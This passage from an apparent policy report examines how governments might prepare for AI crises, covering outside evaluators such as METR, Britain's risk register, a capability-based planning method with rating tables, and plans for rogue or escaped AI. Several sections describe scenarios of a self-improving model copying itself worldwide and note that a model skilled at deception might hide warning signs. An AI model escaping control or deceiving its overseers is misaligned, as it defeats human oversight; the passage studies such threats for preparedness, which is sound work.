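An AI crisis could combine both problems, and a system that can imitate voices could add a third by sending out false instructions in the governor's name. Suppose a city's phones work only now and then, and people are receiving recorded messages saying the tap water is poisoned. The waterworks operators are the first people who could find out whether that is true. They could switch to manual controls, test the water and send someone to the radio station with the result. Charities that deliver meals could tell elderly people at the door, and a church or mosque could put up a notice. Residents would have reason to believe these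 messages because they know the people bringing them.

Reporters could ask the city, the model's developer and an independent evaluator the same questions and publish where the answers differed. This would be particularly valuable if officials had blamed a foreign state too early, since the government might be slow to correct itself. But reporters under pressure could repeat a convincing fake, so they would need to confirm a statement with someone they had met, on a line they had tested.

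These arrangements only work if people make them beforehand. The radio station has to know who can speak for the waterworks, and the charities need a paper list of addresses and an agreed place to meet. An emergency agency could maintain these links cheaply by including the groups in its ordinary storm exercises. It should also let them give practical advice without waiting for approval, which might never arrive.

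Local groups cannot explain what the AI system is or whether it is likely to attack again. An evaluator might know, but METR's agreement with Anthropic lets the company remove confidential information before publication. Companies and evaluators would need a faster procedure for emergencies, such as a two-hour limit for the company to object to a public warning.

### How far governments can rely on outsiders

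METR has no legal authority over the companies it assesses. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

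Congress could guarantee access, at least after a serious incident, and require developers to tell the government whenever they refuse an evaluator's request. It could also require them to give government testers every assessment unredacted. This would largely answer Byrne's complaint without disclosing anything to competitors.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's conditions are narrower. They mainly concern money and control, and include a ban on evaluators holding shares in the company.

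METR's record is a partial answer, since it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its public claims in November. But nobody can know whether a team with no ties to Anthropic would have been harsher. Applying the accountants' rules strictly would also exclude many of the few people who can do this work. Governments have the same difficulty. In a House of Commons (2026) letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a British agency that spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. A practical compromise would be for a second team with different ties to repeat the most important parts of an assessment.

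Because METR refuses company money, it depends on donors. Many donors to AI safety work already believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may prefer to fund evaluators who look for catastrophic risks. Public funding would broaden the range of interests among funders, although the Commerce testing centre's experience shows the risks of political control. Multi-year grants from more than one source would make it harder for any single funder to use its money as a threat.

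The small size of independent research groups is a more immediate limit. The assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In an emergency, the developer, several governments and the press might all want to talk to those six people on the same day. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says repeatable tests matter as well as access. If others could easily run METR's tests, government staff could do some of the work.

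Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that held the secrets of several developers would attract more capable thieves. Keeping the evidence on each company's own computers would reduce that risk, but would also make it easier for a company to cut off the evaluators' access.

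Few people at these organisations have security clearances, so they might be unable to see the intelligence officials were using. A formal crisis role could address this and several of the other problems. The government would choose a few evaluators in advance, pay them a retainer, clear some of their staff and agree with developers that the evaluators could start work within a day of an incident. The evaluators would probably become more cautious about criticising a government that paid them and shared its secrets with them. It would therefore be sensible to keep at least one capable group out of the arrangement to examine the response afterwards.

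## Planning for AI crises that cannot be forecast

A government cannot prepare equally for every AI crisis, so it has to choose which staff, agreements and legal powers to arrange first. The usual way to choose is to list possible emergencies, score each one by its estimated likelihood and harm, and prepare most for those with the highest scores. This works fairly well for floods, which have happened many times, but no government has a comparable record of AI systems escaping their developers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments instead look for abilities that would help in many AI crises, without guessing which one will come.

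### Britain's risk register

Britain ranks the most serious risks to the country in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified, and publishes a public version called the National Risk Register. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, the department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase.

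According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. A speaker in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as saying, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two for malicious attacks. Officials would presumably look five years ahead for the risk of a model escaping by itself, but only two for the risk of hackers stealing one.

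A longer period does not make the likelihood easier to estimate. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10 to 20 percent. That would score 4 on the British scale (5 to 25 percent). Someone who thought the chance was 0.1 percent would give it a 1. For the same damage, the average harm (likelihood multiplied by damage) would be 100 to 200 times higher under the first estimate than under the second. AI's position on the list would therefore depend mainly on whom officials had asked.

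In practice, the British government keeps AI off the register because it classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage. The register covers acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. Asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the register's next edition would include loss of control, the minister, Dan Jarvis, did not say, but pointed out that the science department's own AI risk register includes such scenarios (Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The chronic label suits a slow loss of jobs or public trust, but an escaped model would need a response within hours. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* notes that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more harmful.

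COVID-19 showed that a government can rank a danger highly and still prepare for the wrong version of it. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues write that the preparations did not account for the spread of the new virus by people without symptoms. After about 211,000 people had died, a member recalled in the House of Lords (2023) that officials had said a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people.

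Much of the UK government's pandemic planning relied on a single scenario, influenza. This was a reasonable choice, and the government argues that any new airborne virus would resemble influenza in important ways, so the plans would overlap. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says the pandemic scenarios now cover all five routes of transmission. The government is also reviewing its whole method so that officials consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

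### How capability-based planning works

Capability-based planning comes from defence, where planners cannot know which war they will have to fight. The US Department of Homeland Security used it in the 2000s to derive a list of emergency capabilities from 15 imagined disasters. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, so the list focused heavily on terrorism, and the same scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues, from a research taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, try to avoid these problems by choosing scenarios according to a fixed pattern.

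The team starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks or accidents, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, it picks three yes-or-no questions and looks for a scenario to match every combination of answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether only a few actors have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself. If several scenarios fit a combination, the team takes the most severe. Three questions give eight combinations, so four complete classes would have 32 scenarios, but the team's library has 28 (or 29, by another count in the paper).

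This pattern gives unfashionable scenarios the same treatment as popular ones. It does not remove bias, because another team could have chosen different questions, but readers can at least see which questions this team chose.

The next step is to list what a government might need to do. Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action on a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for example, is the ability to cut an AI system off from its chips. They list 65 capabilities, and a full study would rate each one against each scenario.

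| Rating | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable (D) | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Whether the response would fail without it, for lack of a realistic substitute | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much it would change the outcome | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
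| Side effects (X) | The harm from using it | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (lasting harm, or harm to people who were in little danger) |
| Severity (S) | How bad the scenario is | 1 (national), 2 (global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's survival) |

Severity describes the scenario, so it is the same for every capability. If a capability does not apply, raters leave its other ratings blank. Otherwise, they write down their reasons before scoring it, so that others can tell whether a disagreement is about the facts or how to use the scale.

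Timing can change a rating completely, since closing one rented account may stop a model on the first day but achieve nothing on the tenth. Raters therefore divide a scenario into points in time and judge a capability at the earliest point when it is needed, it can reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act. This may overrate some measures, because a real cabinet might act days later than raters assume. Officials in the European exercises spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis at all.

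### Choosing between capabilities

A government needs a decision rule to turn these ratings into priorities. A no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

A worst-case rule looks only at threats to humanity's survival and favours capabilities that have no substitute:

worst-case score = number of scenarios in which N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3

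The invented ratings below compare two capabilities, a standing crisis group of officials and AI companies and the power to cut off computing across whole data centres. The four numbers in each cell are A, N, E and X.

| Scenario | S | Crisis group | Computing cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI agents to attack hospitals | 1 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 3 |
| A virus designed with AI spreads between countries | 2 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
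| A self-improving model copies itself around the world | 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| An official uses AI agents to rig an election | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 |
| **No-regret score** | | **3** | **1** |
| **Worst-case score** | | **0** | **1** |

The crisis group is clearly the best option under the no-regret rule, because it helps somewhat against the criminals, the virus and the escaped model, and holding meetings does little harm. It does not count in the election scenario, because the official might control the group. The computing cut-off would be the most effective measure against the escaped model, but it does not count there because it would also disable services that millions of people rely on.

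Under the worst-case rule, only the escaped model matters and side effects are irrelevant. The rule favors the cut-off over the crisis group because nothing could replace the cut-off, whereas officials without a crisis group could still telephone the cloud companies one by one. A government that could afford only one of the two would have to choose between covering many moderate dangers and covering a single extreme one.

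Mengesha and colleagues offer other rules. A strict one counts only capabilities that would have a major effect (E = 3) without severe side effects, and a cautious one counts only those with no downside beyond the money and effort of using them (X = 1). None of the rules uses the D rating, which instead shows which capabilities a government has to build beforehand and which it could improvise.

The rules do not weight scenarios by likelihood, because that would require the forecasts the method is meant to avoid. But the choice of scenarios still implicitly weights the scores. If a team added five more cyberattacks to the table, any capability that helped against cyberattacks would gain up to five points. The scores also exclude the cost of building each capability, so a team can use them to rank capabilities but not to set a budget.

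### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, instead of recruiting a panel of experts. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs, with up to five ratings for each. They also tried using language models as raters, but think someone should first check the models against human experts. They say they do not hold strongly to their results, which are best read as a demonstration.

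Coordination ranked high under most rules, particularly coordination among government institutions and joint action with other countries. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could start working on coordination before agreeing how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two steps that would be inexpensive, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships with companies and foreign regulators already exist.

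But the no-regret rule favours measures that help a little in almost every scenario. When the team counted only capabilities with a major effect, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios. Containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 percent, more than any other capability. A government that worked only on coordination might therefore assemble the right people quickly and find that they had no way to stop the system.

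The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and some needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. If a government had all 12, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work would be about 28 percent (0.9^12). With 99 percent reliability for each, it would be 89 percent. The outlook may be less bleak than this, because one or two raters could easily overlook a substitute, and a response that partly fails may still save lives.

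One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", required none of the 13 capabilities. The list may lack the right one, or a race between countries may not be the kind of problem that an emergency response can solve.

The raters thought 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since health departments already deal with outbreaks and cyber agencies with break-ins, while no agency has experience recapturing a model.

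### Plans for loss of control

Most earlier AI plans cover one kind of danger in depth. For loss of control, Somani and colleagues at RAND combine emergency preparation with preventive measures, such as better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers. Prevention matters more here than in most emergencies because the available responses are so poor. Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined technical ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One is to release a specialised AI to hunt it down, but Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people might lose control of that AI too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would probably fail.

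Shutdown plans and response teams are useful only if people can still regain control, even at great expense. For cases where they cannot, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience that would limit what an AI system could attack. Officials might not know which case they faced until the response had failed, so they would be wise to put some money into both response and resilience.

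Capability-based planning also does not specify when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning signs for loss of control, including scheming, manipulation and deception. It wants technical staff and executives to agree on how to respond before a system crosses a critical threshold. The two approaches would work well together, since capabilities could be prepared in advance and used when warning signs appear. But a model skilled at deception might show few signs of it.

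The 2024 proposal by Wasil and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but parts of it are still useful. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor steals model weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US government would detect the threat, how it could respond and where it would fall short. They recommended regular interviews with AI companies' employees, government inspectors based at the companies, emergency drills, and written plans that specify what would trigger their use. METR's staff at Anthropic resemble such inspectors, but they are there only by invitation.

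In the loss-of-control scenario, one generation of models makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the emergency begins with the next generation, which makes it ten times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate uses a different measure, so it does not show that the scenario is coming true, but a planner would find it harder to dismiss the starting conditions as far-fetched now than in 2024.

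### China's four phases

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. The phases form a loop because a review after one emergency can improve preparation for the next.

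In September 2025, a national standards committee applied the four phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The committee calls on companies to prepare for incidents, monitor their services continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their response afterwards. Agreed levels of severity could save officials from arguing about how serious an incident is.

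So far, however, Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk while companies are still building a model remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if its model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policies would strengthen the first two phases, but China would still need people who could contain a model that had escaped.

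### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, and many measures that build it help whatever the cause. A hospital that can work from paper records for three days is better prepared for a rogue AI, a criminal hacker or a failed software update. The British government already prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A witness told the Lords committee that concentrating on specific dangers can weaken this general resilience. Other witnesses blamed its weakening on the pursuit of efficiency, which removes the spare stock and staff needed in an unexpected emergency.

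Jackson (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even if developers take precautions. He recommends firebreaks, which keep an accident from spreading, and the means to respond to the accidents that still happen.

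Jackson also argues that resilience could help a country win the competition over AI. The country that develops advanced AI first starts benefiting early, but it also suffers losses from accidents. In his four imagined futures, the overall result ranges from a large net gain to a large net loss. In the two middle futures, a rival that adopts AI later but loses 5 percent less to accidents eventually overtakes the leader.

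How quickly a late-starting rival with lower accident costs catches up with the leader depends heavily on how large those costs are. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 95, leaving a net gain of 5. A rival with 5 percent lower accident costs gains 9.75 a year. If the rival starts four years late, its total gains match the leader's about eight years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20, the annual gains are 80 and 81, and the rival catches up 324 years after the leader began. Jackson himself describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest.

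The competitive argument is therefore weak unless accidents become very damaging, but resilience is still worth investing in as insurance. It is particularly useful when nobody can forecast the crisis, because planners don't have to agree on which one is likely. But it cannot replace the ability to stop a dangerous system. A hospital can work on paper for a few days, but an AI system that is still spreading could attack it again as soon as its computers are back online.

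### Whether a plan helps without skilled people

Witnesses to the Lords committee disagreed about whether the British government lacked skills or organisation. Brooke Rogers, a professor of behavioural science and security, said emergency planning skills were lacking and that such work was often only one part of an official's job. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, thought the skills mostly existed but that the government did not know how to find and organise the people who had them.

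If Letwin's diagnosis also applies to AI, a plan could be very useful. Plenty of people can test a model for dangerous abilities, though most work outside government, and a plan can list who they are, who will call them and what agreement lets them start. But a plan cannot supply a skill that nobody has, and if Vermeer is right, nobody knows how to recapture a model that has spread around the world. Writing the plan would still have some value, because officials would learn that they should spend on preventing the spread and on backups.

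The D rating in capability-based planning assumes a generically competent government, so a favourable rating does not mean that a particular country could do the job. For example, the understaffed US agency that defends civilian networks might be unable to improvise something that the raters thought any capable government could. Mengesha and colleagues accept that each country would need a separate audit of what it can do.

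Britain has begun to check its emergency plans more thoroughly. In 2021, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergencies could not formally audit other departments' preparations. In 2026, the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and for the first time had a dedicated team challenge the results. It has also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023. But the assessment measures readiness against the government's existing worst-case scenarios, so it will probably miss weaknesses that only an AI crisis would expose. Mengesha and colleagues want to add their AI scenarios to this assessment, which would be much easier than creating a new one.

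A plan that nobody can carry out may be worse than none, because it reassures people. Before COVID-19, British officials believed that other governments regarded their risk assessment as a gold standard. An unannounced drill would be a cheap safeguard against the same overconfidence about AI. Officials could choose one measure from the plan, such as isolating a model in a data centre, and ask the person responsible to demonstrate it on a practice system that day. If nobody can do it, they should remove the measure from the options they would offer a president or prime minister until somebody has learned how.
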